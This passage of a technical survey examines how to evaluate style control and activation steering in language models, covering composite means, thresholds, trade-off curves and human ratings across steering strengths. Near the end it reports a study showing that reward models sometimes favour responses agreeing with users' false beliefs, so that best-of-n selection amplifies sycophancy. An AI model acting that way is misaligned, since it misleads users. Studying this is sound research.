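Their comparison of the geometric mean with this J changes both the formula and the order of the calculation. The column of products separates the effects of these two changes. Multiplying the averages still leaves the program level with UNMT and DLSM, while multiplying sentence by sentence cuts its score by almost two thirds and hardly affects theirs. The order of the calculation therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference. On a second task, imitating Shakespeare, the program beat UNMT but not DLSM on the geometric mean.

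Of the 23 papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed, only five combined their measures, and three reported absolute performance after combining them sentence by sentence. Readers can't calculate a sentence-level combination themselves without the scores for each text.

### Which mean to use

The kind of mean also matters. Ge and colleagues use geometric and harmonic means to combine BLEU and the classifier's style score for their formality rewrites, and the arithmetic means can be calculated from the same scores.

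| Method | BLEU | Style | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 50.2 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 14.7 | 7.9 |
| Plain instructions | 50.8 | 20.0 | 35.4 | 31.9 | 28.7 |
| Prompt tuning | 16.2 | 76.7 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 26.8 |
| Imaginary word | 38.7 | 71.9 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 50.3 |

Plain instructions score higher than prompt tuning on the harmonic mean but lower on the geometric mean. The geometric mean rises when one score grows by a larger factor than the other shrinks. Switching from plain instructions to prompt tuning divides BLEU by 3.1 but multiplies the style score by 3.8. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the lower of the two scores, which is style for plain instructions (20.0) and BLEU for prompt tuning (16.2). Even a perfect style score of 100 would have raised prompt tuning's harmonic mean only to 27.9, below the 28.7 for plain instructions.

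Neither ranking of the two methods is correct, because one mostly copied the input and the other mostly ignored it. The human ratings of rewriting can't be used to rank them, because those ratings left out plain instructions. The imaginary word ranks first on every mean, so the choice of mean doesn't affect the study's main conclusion.

The harmonic mean has another weakness when the scores come from different measures. BLEU and classifier accuracy both run from 0 to 100, but a BLEU score of 50 and an accuracy of 50% aren't equally good. If every BLEU score were doubled, so that the scale ran to 200, the harmonic means would be 33.4 for plain instructions and 45.6 for prompt tuning, and the order would reverse. Doubling BLEU wouldn't change the order of the geometric means, but the geometric mean depends on where the scale starts. A text marked (2, 0) on a scale from 0 to 2 has a geometric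 mean of 0. The same text on a scale from 1 to 3 gets (3, 1) and a mean of 1.7. A scale from 1 to 5 therefore penalizes a complete failure less than a scale that starts at 0, even with the same formula.

### The AxBench score

In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues combine a model judge's marks for concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f) in each text:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

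Each mark is 0, 1 or 2, so H has only five possible values:

| Marks, in any order | H |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Any 0 | 0 |

As intended, the formula prevents text from scoring well if it includes the concept but ignores the request. But it treats the three marks alike, so a score of 1.5 could mean a faint concept, a loose connection to the request or clumsy writing. A score of 0 is even less informative because it can result from steering too weakly, which leaves no trace of the concept, or too strongly, which fills the text with the concept so that it never addresses the request.

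*AxBench* reports low average combined scores. Over two models and two layers of each, prompting averages 0.894 out of 2 and difference-in-means steering averages 0.239. The steering average would be about the same if 16% of the texts scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, and it wouldn't show what was wrong with the texts that scored 0.

The composite also determines how strongly the model is steered. For each concept, the researchers try 14 steering strengths, pick the one with the highest composite on five instructions, and report its result on five others. This avoids choosing and testing on the same instructions, but every published score still describes a setting chosen for its high composite. A user who cares more about relevance would have chosen a weaker setting, where the methods could rank differently.

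A low composite score may also reflect how researchers set up a method more than what the method can do. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, averaged only 0.165 in *AxBench*. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and got close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning.

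### A gain and two losses in one number

Xenos and colleagues applied the same formula to human ratings. Their new steering method scored 1.01, well ahead of the older methods, and beat each of the other methods on 58% to 67% of the instructions they shared. They point out that the score doesn't show the method's losses on fluency and relevance.

Their wording still makes the losses easy to miss. They report that the new method was equal to or better than unsteered text on relevance for 59% of instructions. At least 35% were ties, so the new method won at most 24% of the time and lost 41%. Some loss against unsteered text is expected, since the unsteered model only had to answer the request.

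The composite can also hide disagreement between judges. People and the model judge both gave the new method 1.01, but across all the texts in the study, people's fluency marks averaged 0.33 higher than the model's. Either that difference was missing from this method's texts, or other differences cancelled it out, or the extra fluency marks went to texts that already had a 0 for something else. The matching scores don't show which of these happened.

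### Thresholds

One alternative is to set a minimum for quality and then compare methods on style or concept alone. This suits a user who needs the text to be fluent and on topic and wants as much style as possible within those limits. The minimum is difficult to choose. Xenos and colleagues repeated their tests on emotions and personality traits with minimums from 50 to 90 instead of their usual 85.

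For emotions, the new method led at every minimum. For personality traits, it improved on the unsteered model by 29% at a minimum of 85, against 24% for Linear-AcT, an older method that changes activations at several layers. At a minimum of 90, Linear-AcT led, 25% to 17%. But on one of the three models, Linear-AcT had no setting that reached 90 for one of the five traits, so its average left that trait out and the comparison no longer covered the same traits as at 85.

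They also added a minimum to the *AxBench* test, which normally has none. The table gives the average increase in the composite over unsteered text. PCA, another older method, steers along the directions in which examples of the concept vary most.

| Minimum for fluency and relevance (out of 2) | Concepts left | New method | Linear-AcT | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | +404% | +198% | +193% |
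| 1.0 | 50 | +368% | +182% | +180% |
| 1.2 | 50 | +303% | +162% | +138% |
| 1.4 | 45 | +193% | +128% | +96% |
| 1.5 | 32 | +184% | +138% | +119% |
| 1.6 | 11 | +91% | +74% | +87% |
| 1.7 | 0 | | | |

All 50 concepts remain up to a minimum of 1.2, so those rows are directly comparable. Across them, the new method's lead over Linear-AcT falls from 206 percentage points to 141. It stays well ahead, but part of its original lead came from settings that a moderately strict user would reject. The figures for minimums above 1.2 are harder to interpret. For example, the results for Linear-AcT and PCA improve between 1.4 and 1.5 only because the analysis dropped 13 concepts, including some that they handled badly.

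### Counting joint successes

Researchers can also set a minimum for every quality and report joint success, the share of texts that meet them all. It is easy to understand as the number of texts out of 100 that someone could use. Xenos and colleagues measured it in 20-turn conversations, counting replies that scored at least 1 out of 2 on both concept and fluency. Their results for Linear-AcT show how much readers can miss by looking only at the separate rates.

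| | First three turns | Last three turns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the concept | 66% | 59% | −7 |
| Fluent | 83% | 76% | −7 |
| Both | 52% | 37% | −15 |

The rates for concept and fluency each fell modestly, but the rate of replies that succeeded on both fell about twice as much. At the start, this joint rate was close to 55%, the product of the two separate rates. By the end, it was only two points above 35%, the lowest value the separate rates allowed, because the concept and fluency increasingly appeared in different replies. Each percentage is based on only 90 replies from 30 conversations, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

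Joint success still depends on where researchers set the minimums and which qualities they include. Here, a reply that mentioned the concept in passing and in awkward prose counted the same as a perfect one. Xenos and colleagues stopped rating relevance after the opening turn because later replies depended on the earlier conversation, so these figures don't show whether the replies stayed on the subject.

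### Trade-off curves

If methods have several settings, comparing them at one setting each can mislead. Suppose one model scores higher on style and another scores higher on naturalness. Readers can't tell from one pair of scores per model whether the models have different strengths, or whether the second could beat the first on both measures at another setting and its developers happened to choose one that favours naturalness.

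In *Rethinking Sentiment Style Transfer*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) compare systems that change the sentiment of reviews. Papers usually report results for one checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Yu and colleagues instead evaluate checkpoints from throughout each model's training and group them into bands of naturalness, as measured by perplexity. In each band they record the best style score and the best content score, averaged over three training runs. Plotting these scores shows which model does better at a given level of naturalness.

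Their human ratings of one checkpoint per model show why they wanted the curves:

| Model | Style (0 to 1) | Content (0 to 5) | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style Transformer | 0.79 | 4.59 | 2.95 |
| Deep Latent Sequence Model | 0.88 | 3.32 | 3.57 |
| Fine Grained Style Transfer | 0.82 | 2.64 | 3.87 |

Each model scores highest on one measure, so any ranking depends on how the measures are weighted. From the curves, Yu and colleagues also found that the Deep Latent Sequence Model reached about the same style accuracy as the Style Transformer while producing more natural text. The Style Transformer preserved the most content, but with some loss of naturalness. Yu and colleagues still had to use judgement to pick the best model, and they chose the Style Transformer.

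Curves take more work because researchers have to score texts at every setting. They usually do this automatically, and errors in the automatic scores affect the whole curve. With the method of Yu and colleagues, the best style score and the best content score in a band may also come from different checkpoints, in which case no single model achieves both.

Averaging can also make a curve misleading. In Xenos and colleagues' tests on emotions, PCA's curve lies well below that of CAA, a form of difference-in-means steering, yet PCA has the higher final score on two of the three models. The curve averages all the emotions at the same strength, while the final score uses the best strength for each emotion. The best strength for PCA varies considerably between emotions, so PCA gains more from separate tuning.

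### Comparing methods without weights

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, propose a way to compare methods on several measures without choosing weights. Instead of a single formula, they consider every scoring rule u that respects the ratings. An allowed rule never gives a lower score to a text that is at least as good on every measure. Method S dominates method S′ if its average score is at least as high under all of these rules:

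$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(\Phi(S))\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[u(\Phi(S'))\right] \quad \text{for every allowed } u$$

Φ(S) is the full set of ratings that a text by method S receives, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts. The procedure removes any method that another one strictly dominates.

Most composite scores, such as a mean, treat the steps between human marks as equal. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be worth the same as the step from 1 to 2. Garces Arias and colleagues avoid this assumption by using only the order of human marks. They use the size of differences only for automatic measures where it is meaningful.

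The method often doesn't pick a winner. It would keep all three of the invented systems A, B and C, because different rules consistent with the ratings favor different systems. A rule that rewards only perfect texts favors C, a rule that follows the lower of the two marks puts A above B, and a rule that follows the higher mark favors B. Keeping all three avoids assuming that one rule is right, but it also keeps a system that never produces a text with both the right subject and the right style. An evaluator who knows that both are necessary should choose a rule that reflects this.

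Garces Arias and colleagues tested the method on 50 prompts, each with one human continuation and five from a language model that picked the next word in a different way for each. Two of the researchers rated the texts without knowing their source. The third measure was an automatic score, itself a harmonic mean of three others, so some of the weighting still happened, but at an earlier stage. They found that none of the five machine methods dominated human writing. This is weaker than showing that human writing is better, and it remains statistically significant only if no more than one of the 50 prompts is unrepresentative.

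Few researchers use such methods. In the same team's survey of papers on text generation, the share that compared systems on several criteria together fell from 10.2% in 2022 to 7.6% in 2024, while the share that reported several measures separately rose from 83.9% to 88.0%.

### The case for a single number

A user has to choose one system and a developer has to choose one steering strength, and either choice involves weighing content against style, even if nobody writes the weights down. Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria*, say that it is often useful to summarise style, meaning and fluency in one number, and that people can choose the combination that suits their application. When the formula is stated, others can disagree with it and recalculate the score. A rater's overall score also involves weights, but the rater doesn't state them and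 they may change from one text to the next.

Stating the weights also makes it possible to check how much they matter. Suppose a user scores the methods of Ge and colleagues as

$$w \times \text{content} + (1 - w) \times \text{style}$$

where w is the weight on content. The imaginary word with context-augmented learning comes first for any w between about 0.24 and 0.83. To prefer plain instructions, a user would have to value content more than five times as much as style. To prefer the version without context-augmented learning, a user would have to value style about three times as much as content. Most users fall between those extremes, so a single ranking is reasonable here, and the raters' overall scores, which take joint success into account, give the same winner.

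The automatic scores for rewriting are less clear-cut. By the same formula, plain instructions beat prompt tuning only if content gets more than 62% of the weight. Reasonable users could choose a weight above or below that, so a paper that ranks the two methods should state its weights and report the separate scores beside the total.

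## What happens as style control is turned up

One way to measure a trade-off is to vary only the strength of a single method and have people rate the texts at each step. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) did this for emotion in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a model towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise at eight strengths, then asked 190 people how strongly the texts conveyed each emotion and how easy the texts were to understand.

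### Six emotions at eight strengths

The model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers used difference-in-means on labelled Reddit comments to find a vector for each emotion at each layer. From the target emotion's average they subtracted the mean of the averages for the contrasting categories:

$$v^{(i)}(t) = \bar{a}^{(i)}(t) - \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s}\bar{a}^{(i)}(c_j)$$

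Here t is the target emotion, c₁ to cₛ are the contrasting categories, and i is the layer. As the model writes, the program adds the vector at every layer:

$$\hat{a}^{(i)}(x) = a^{(i)}(x) + \lambda\, v^{(i)}(t)$$

The researchers varied the steering strength λ from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. They stopped at 0.35 because stronger settings had often produced incoherent text in early trials.

There were 19 prompts, such as comparing coffee with tea or writing a letter to one's parents. Each participant read the texts for one prompt in random order, with ten participants per prompt. They rated every text from 0 to 7 for each of the six emotions and for comprehensibility. The table shows the average ratings for three of the target emotions.

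| Strength | Disgust | Comprehensibility | Fear | Comprehensibility | Anger | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 | 0.91 | 5.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 5.86 | 1.35 | 5.78 | 1.11 | 5.90 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 5.87 | 2.29 | 5.84 | 1.97 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 | 1.63 | 5.66 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 2.53 | 5.43 | 2.34 | 5.58 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 | 2.95 | 5.16 |
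| 0.30 | 4.60 | 3.47 | 4.50 | 4.90 | 3.36 | 5.00 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 | 3.10 | 4.10 |

Sadness rose from 1.35 to 3.54. Joy rose from 2.57 to 4.63 at a strength of 0.30, then fell to 3.83. Surprise did not rise, starting at 1.47 and ending at 1.18.

Comprehensibility hardly changed up to a steering strength of 0.15. The unsteered texts were the same for every emotion, yet their average ratings in the table range from 5.79 to 5.91, so a rating difference of 0.1 means little. Beyond a strength of 0.15 to 0.20, the texts became harder to follow, especially those steered towards disgust and surprise. Texts steered towards joy and sadness became only slightly less comprehensible, even at the highest strength.

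Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, adjusted for each emotion. This is cautious, since it produces only about a third of the full rise in disgust, fear or anger. At 0.25, the texts show 81% to 93% of the rise but lose 0.6 to 1.2 points of comprehensibility. For disgust, the last two steps do more harm than good, adding 0.32 points of emotion but removing 1.89 points of comprehensibility.

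The exact turning points are uncertain because each average comes from 190 ratings of only 19 texts, one per prompt. The small number of texts may also be why anger dips between 0.10 and 0.15.

### Emotions that were not the target

People rated all six emotions, so the study also shows how steering towards one emotion changed the others. Steering towards anger raised disgust from 0.70 to 2.68 and cut joy from 2.43 to 0.59. Steering towards disgust at a strength of 0.25 raised anger to 2.97, slightly above the 2.95 reached by steering towards anger itself. People also rated texts steered towards fear as sadder.

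If raters had scored only the target emotion, these texts would have counted as successes. The automatic emotion classifier also missed much of the overlap, since usually only its score for the target emotion rose. Anger was the exception. When it was the target, the classifier's anger score rose only to about 0.2 out of 1, while its disgust score passed 0.5.

### Two figures that are easy to misread

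The abstract reports inter-rater reliability of 0.71 to 0.87, but this is for the average of ten raters and excludes surprise, which reached only 0.28. A single rater's reliability was 0.24 to 0.43 for the other five emotions and 0.05 for surprise. The curves therefore describe a group's perception rather than any individual user's. Surprise probably had such low reliability partly because steering barely changed it, which left raters few differences to agree on.

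The abstract also gives a mean correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic "quality ratings", but in the body of the paper this number comes from ratings of emotion. For each emotion, the researchers correlated people's average ratings at the eight strengths with the classifier's scores, and 0.776 is the mean of these correlations, which ranged from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust. A different model rated comprehensibility. Its curves had a similar shape to the human ones, but the 0.776 does not measure that similarity. It also does not show that the classifier can judge a single text, since each correlation compares only eight averages.

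### Readable text and relevant text

Participants never rated whether a text answered its prompt, so the study does not by itself show a loss of content fidelity.

The printed examples suggest that the topic can stay the same while the details change. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about breakfast, school, an office job and television. At an anger strength of 0.2, the text still followed a family through its day, but the parents couldn't afford new clothes for the children or a washing machine. Steering changed the facts in this example, although Diallo and colleagues compare style to a filter that leaves the facts alone.

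A rater would still have to call this text relevant, because the prompt did not say how rich the family was. Another of the 19 prompts asked for a summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, where the same freedom with details would produce errors.

### Measurements of topic

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured relevance directly, but with a model judge instead of people. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviours included writing in capital letters, talking like a pirate, personality traits, deception and imitating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, coherence and relevance, using a separate call for each.

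As steering strength increased, relevance and coherence fell steadily, approaching zero at the highest settings. The behaviour score rose at first, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then fell. Past that peak, stronger steering lost both the style and the topic, so there was no longer a trade-off between them. A minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

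In Bas and Novak's study, relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. They describe the 44.0 as an average over all trials and do not state the steering strength, so it may include settings that nobody would choose. Their relevance score also penalises hallucination, which was one of the 50 target behaviours, so a text successfully steered towards hallucination would lose marks by definition. The steady fall in relevance as steering strength increases is better evidence of a trade-off than the size of this gap.

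Relevance sometimes declines less evenly. In *PIVOT* (2026), which steers a tutoring model towards particular teaching moves, relevance and fluency stay high at small to moderate strengths and then drop sharply. In such cases, a developer can gain some control with little loss of relevance or fluency by keeping the strength below the drop. The target concept may also appear quite suddenly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that its presence, as judged by a model, follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases.

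Even grammar can change the subject. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered two models towards a verb tense or aspect (such as the progressive "is driving"). They compared steered and unsteered outputs with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning:

| Task | Similarity to unsteered output |
|---|---|
| Write any sentence | 0.56 |
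| Repeat a given sentence | 0.69 |
| Put a given sentence into another tense or aspect | 0.77 |

In the first task, the model wrote a sentence about a sunset over the ocean without steering, and one about a new school policy when steered towards the future tense. The prompt allowed any sentence, so this change of subject is not a failure of content fidelity. Repetition is a stricter test, and there the steered model turned "He has thought about this" into "He had not thought about anything else", which is in the right tense but changes the meaning.

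The scores probably exaggerate the drift somewhat. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) finds that many automatic measures of content cannot distinguish changes in style from errors in content, so their scores fall as the style shifts further.

Human ratings would help to settle this, but there are very few that bear on it. No published study seems to have asked people to rate topic at several steering strengths. The nearest ones each lack a part:

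- Xenos and colleagues had people rate relevance, but only at the strength chosen for each method.
- *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) had reviewers judge 320 pairs of outputs without knowing the strength. They said which output showed the concept, not which kept to the subject.
- In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five of the researchers each made 200 comparisons, on emotional expression and fluency.

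Human ratings therefore support the claim that strong steering makes text harder to understand, but the claim that stronger steering makes text less on-topic is based on automatic scores.

### Reading a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve puts style on one axis and content or readability on the other. Each point is one method at one setting. It helps to label each point with its control strength, which neither axis shows.

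In the emotion study, texts steered towards fear and disgust at a strength of 0.30 conveyed those emotions about equally strongly, scoring 4.50 for fear and 4.60 for disgust. But the disgust texts were much harder to understand, scoring 3.47 for comprehensibility compared with 4.90 for the fear texts. Texts steered towards anger were both less angry and harder to understand at 0.35, the last setting, than at 0.30.

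To compare two methods, a reader can pick a level of style and see which method keeps more content at that level. A method that keeps more content at every level is better for every user. If neither does, the choice depends on how much style the user wants.

Comparing methods at the same strength can mislead, because the number has no common meaning. Suppose method B uses the same vector as method A but at twice the length:

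$$h + \alpha v_B = h + 2\alpha v_A$$

B at a strength of 2 then produces exactly the same text as A at 4. A comparison with both set to 2 would probably show more style and less content in B, even though the methods are identical and their trade-off curves would coincide.

The strength needed can differ widely between models. Klerings and colleagues needed strengths of 5 to 25 for Llama and 100 to 250 for Qwen, whose activations are larger. Xenos and colleagues instead set the strength as a fraction of each activation's length. That makes the numbers easier to compare, but the same fraction can still have different effects in different models. The effect also depends on how many layers are steered, so the 0.15 that Diallo and colleagues recommend applies only to steering every layer of their model.

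Choosing the best strength for each method is fairer but still gives only one point per method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and plotted curves for those with an adjustable strength. The table shows single points for five of them on Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini scored the texts from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model.

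| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed instruction with the concept filled in | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Steering with a strength that varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference-in-means steering | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The tailored prompt beats difference-in-means steering on all three measures. It also beats the fixed instruction, so the wording of a prompt matters a good deal. Heyman and Vandeputte's method (fourth row) expresses the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt but loses over four times as much relevance. These two points alone are not enough to tell whether the method would do better at a lower strength.

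On both models that Yang and colleagues tested, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt also caused more side effects. Their measure of side effects averages eleven equally weighted losses, including losses in mathematics and safety, so it covers more than topic. Steering is still useful for someone who wants more of the concept than a prompt can deliver and accepts the additional side effects.

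### Where turning up the style costs little

Prompting a capable model can change the strength of a simple style with almost no loss of relevance to the topic. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, asked models for ten degrees of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness, with phrases such as "a little bit angry". GPT-4's answers averaged 0.99 or 1.00 for relevance on every attribute. This leaves little room for a collapse at the strongest degree, because even if the other nine were perfect, an average of 0.99 would put it at about 0.9.

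The judge was GPT-4-turbo, a close relative of the model that did best, so human raters might have given lower scores. The researchers also chose the wording for each model partly because it kept relevance high. But the same procedure gave Mistral 7B a relevance of only 0.72 to 0.83 with prompting, which suggests that the model's ability matters. Steering inside the weaker models gave 0.67 to 0.97, and for Mistral it kept relevance higher than prompting did on four of the five attributes.

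These styles are also easy to name. When researchers prompted GPT-4 to write in the styles of book authors, it kept nearly all the requested content but showed little of the style. A claim that there is no trade-off therefore needs support from a curve that covers a useful range of style strength.

### Choosing the strength for each text

Settings that trade content for style predate activation steering. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) built a rewriting model that combined its representations of neighbouring source words within a window of adjustable width. With a window of one word, the model received every word separately and tended to replace words one at a time. A wider window passed on less detail, so the style was easier to change but more content could be lost. The developer chose one width for all texts.

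Any single setting is a compromise if texts differ in how strongly they can be steered before they fail. One prompt may work up to a strength of 0.30 while another fails at 0.15, so the average over many prompts would decline gradually even if each text failed suddenly. Consistent with this, the standard deviation of the comprehensibility marks in the emotion study grew from 1.52 to 2.47 as the strength of disgust rose from 0 to 0.35. Some of that spread comes from differences between readers, but Diallo and colleagues also attribute it to the prompts.

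Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, therefore search for a strength for each text. Their task is to rewrite a passage in the style of a sample by another author. The program starts from a general setting and raises the strength in small steps until the output breaks down, which means that it repeats its own ending or reaches the length limit without finishing. If the first attempt already fails, the program lowers the strength until the text recovers. It then refines the choice within the workable range by looking for a high value of

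$$J(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha\,|y_\alpha|}{1 + P(\alpha)}$$

where |y_α| is the length of the output. The penalty P grows when steering moves the model's word probabilities far from their unsteered values or concentrates them on a few words.

With one fixed strength for all texts, the style score peaked near 0.5 and similarity in meaning dropped sharply beyond that. The search matched the best style score, 0.48, while keeping similarity at 0.69, a better combination than any fixed strength gave. The search never compared the meaning of the output with that of the source, so avoiding breakdown alone seems to have preserved some of the content.

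This evidence comes from automatic scores of rewritten text. People preferred the full method to TinyStyler, a trained rewriting system, in 114 of the 185 judgements that were not ties, but they did not compare it with using a fixed strength. The search is also slower because the program has to write several versions of each text.

Other methods use information about the prompt to set the steering strength. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) draws the strength from a distribution that depends on how similar the prompt's concept vector is to the steering vector. Testing any such method requires judging each text. The rubric in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) has separate labels for relevant texts that lack the concept and relevant texts that show it. A developer who sees the first label knows to steer harder, but could not know this from a composite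 score of 0.

A developer can also steer during only part of a sentence. In a small case study, Klerings and colleagues tried to put "It is snowing" into the past tense. Steering just before the verb gave "It was snowing", while steering throughout the sentence gave "It was a day".

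## Why style pulls the text off its topic

A simple probability argument, which doesn't depend on the model's internal workings, explains much of why stronger style control makes text less relevant. A language model could answer a request with many texts, some more probable than others. Style control raises the probability of strongly styled texts. If those texts tend to be off topic, relevance falls.

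### Control as reweighting

Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes text x without any control. Give each text a style score s(x), and let a be the strength of the control. The controlled model writes x with probability

$$p_a(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{a\,s(x)}}{Z(a)}, \qquad Z(a) = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{a\,s(x)}$$

At a = 0, the probabilities stay the same. At a = 1, one extra point of style multiplies a text's weight by about 2.7, and at a = 2 by about 7.4. Dividing by Z(a) makes the probabilities add up to one again.

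Now let c(x) be 1 if the text is on topic and 0 if not, so that content fidelity is C(a), the total probability of the on-topic texts. A small increase in a changes the probability of each text at the rate

$$\frac{d\,p_a(x)}{da} = p_a(x)\,\big(s(x) - \mathbb{E}_a[s]\big)$$

where 𝔼ₐ is the average over the controlled model's texts. A text therefore gains probability only if its style score is above the current average. Adding up the changes over the on-topic texts gives

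$$\frac{dC}{da} = \mathbb{E}_a[c\,s] - \mathbb{E}_a[c]\,\mathbb{E}_a[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_a(c, s)$$

The rate of change of content is the covariance between being on topic and the style score. Since c is either 0 or 1, the covariance also equals

$$C(1-C)\,\big(\bar{s}_{\text{on}} - \bar{s}_{\text{off}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the style scores of on-topic and off-topic texts. Content falls only while on-topic texts are, on average, less strongly styled than the rest.

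### A worked example

Suppose a model writes four kinds of text in answer to a request. The numbers are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Kind of text | Share without control | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| On topic, plain | 0.60 | 0 |
| On topic, styled | 0.15 | 1 |
| Off topic, strongly styled | 0.05 | 2 |
| Off topic, plain | 0.20 | 0 |

Off-topic texts have a higher average style score (0.4) than on-topic texts (0.2), so content starts to fall as soon as the control is turned on. At strength a = 1, the four shares have weights of 0.60, 0.41, 0.37 and 0.20, which total 1.58. On-topic texts account for 1.01 of that, or 64%. The table gives the results for other strengths, counting a text as styled if its style score is above 0.

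| Strength a | Content | Style | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.13 |

The first step is worthwhile because it raises style by 0.29 and lowers content by only 0.11. The second raises style by 0.34 but lowers content by 0.27, and joint success falls slightly. Joint success peaks at a strength of about 1.4. The texts that succeed on both all have a style score of 1, so their probability rises only until the average style score of all texts reaches 1. Beyond that point, stronger control shifts probability from these texts to off-topic ones.

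Now give both styled groups a score of 1. Content becomes

$$C(a) = \frac{0.60 + 0.15\,e^a}{0.80 + 0.20\,e^a} = 0.75$$

at every strength, because styled texts are equally common among on-topic and off-topic texts and the score no longer prefers one kind to the other. At a = 3, style reaches 0.83 and joint success 0.63. If the on-topic styled texts score 2 and the off-topic ones 1, content even rises, to 0.98 at a = 3. All three versions start with the same texts in the same proportions, and only the scores differ.

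The drop in content also depends on the share of texts that are on topic before style control is applied. Suppose a better model starts with 99% of its texts on topic, and the mix of styles within the on-topic texts and within the off-topic texts is the same as before. At a = 2 its content falls only to 0.95, compared with 0.37 for the first model. The control shifts the odds by the same factor in both cases, but the better model has far fewer off-topic texts to promote. This may partly explain why GPT-4 kept almost perfect relevance when Zhou and colleagues varied simple styles, while Mistral 7B did not.

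Content can eventually fall even if its covariance with style is positive at the start. For example, a model's texts might be 50% on topic and plain, 25% on topic with a style score of 1, 24% off topic and plain, and 1% off topic with a score of 3. On-topic texts are more strongly styled on average, so content rises at first, from 0.75 to 0.76 at a = 0.5. But the share of off-topic texts with a score of 3 grows fastest, and content falls to 0.73 at a = 1 and 0.35 at a = 2, a trade-off that a developer who tested only weak settings would not see.

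Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this result in general form while studying a different side effect, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false beliefs. They show that the total change in any property c, from no control to strength a, is

$$C(a) - C(0) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(c,\; e^{a s}\big)}{Z(a)}$$

where the covariance is over the uncontrolled model's texts. The exponential explains why a few texts with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change.

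They also tested whether the direction is predictable. They took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored the responses with reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. The more answers the model wrote, the more often the kept answer agreed with the user on the questions where agreement scored higher, and the less often on the others. Nobody seems to have tested topic and style this way, but the same method would work.

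### How a learned style picks up subjects

Style scores usually come from examples, and examples of a person's style are also examples of that person's subjects. Suppose the score compares how probable a text is in the writing of a person u with how probable it is in general. If we treat a text as a subject t and a manner of writing m, the score splits into two parts:

$$s(x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid u)}{P(x)} = \log\frac{P(t \mid u)}{P(t)} + \log\frac{P(m \mid t, u)}{P(m \mid t)}$$

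The first part measures only how much more often this person writes about the subject than other people do, while the second is what a user means by style. If 40% of a politician's posts attack opponents, against 1% of all posts, any text that attacks those opponents gains log 40, or about 3.7 points, however it is worded. A text about C++ loses points if the politician hardly ever mentions programming. The covariance is therefore most negative for requests on subjects far from the person's usual ones. Ge and colleagues used keywords to try to keep the first part out of the trained word.

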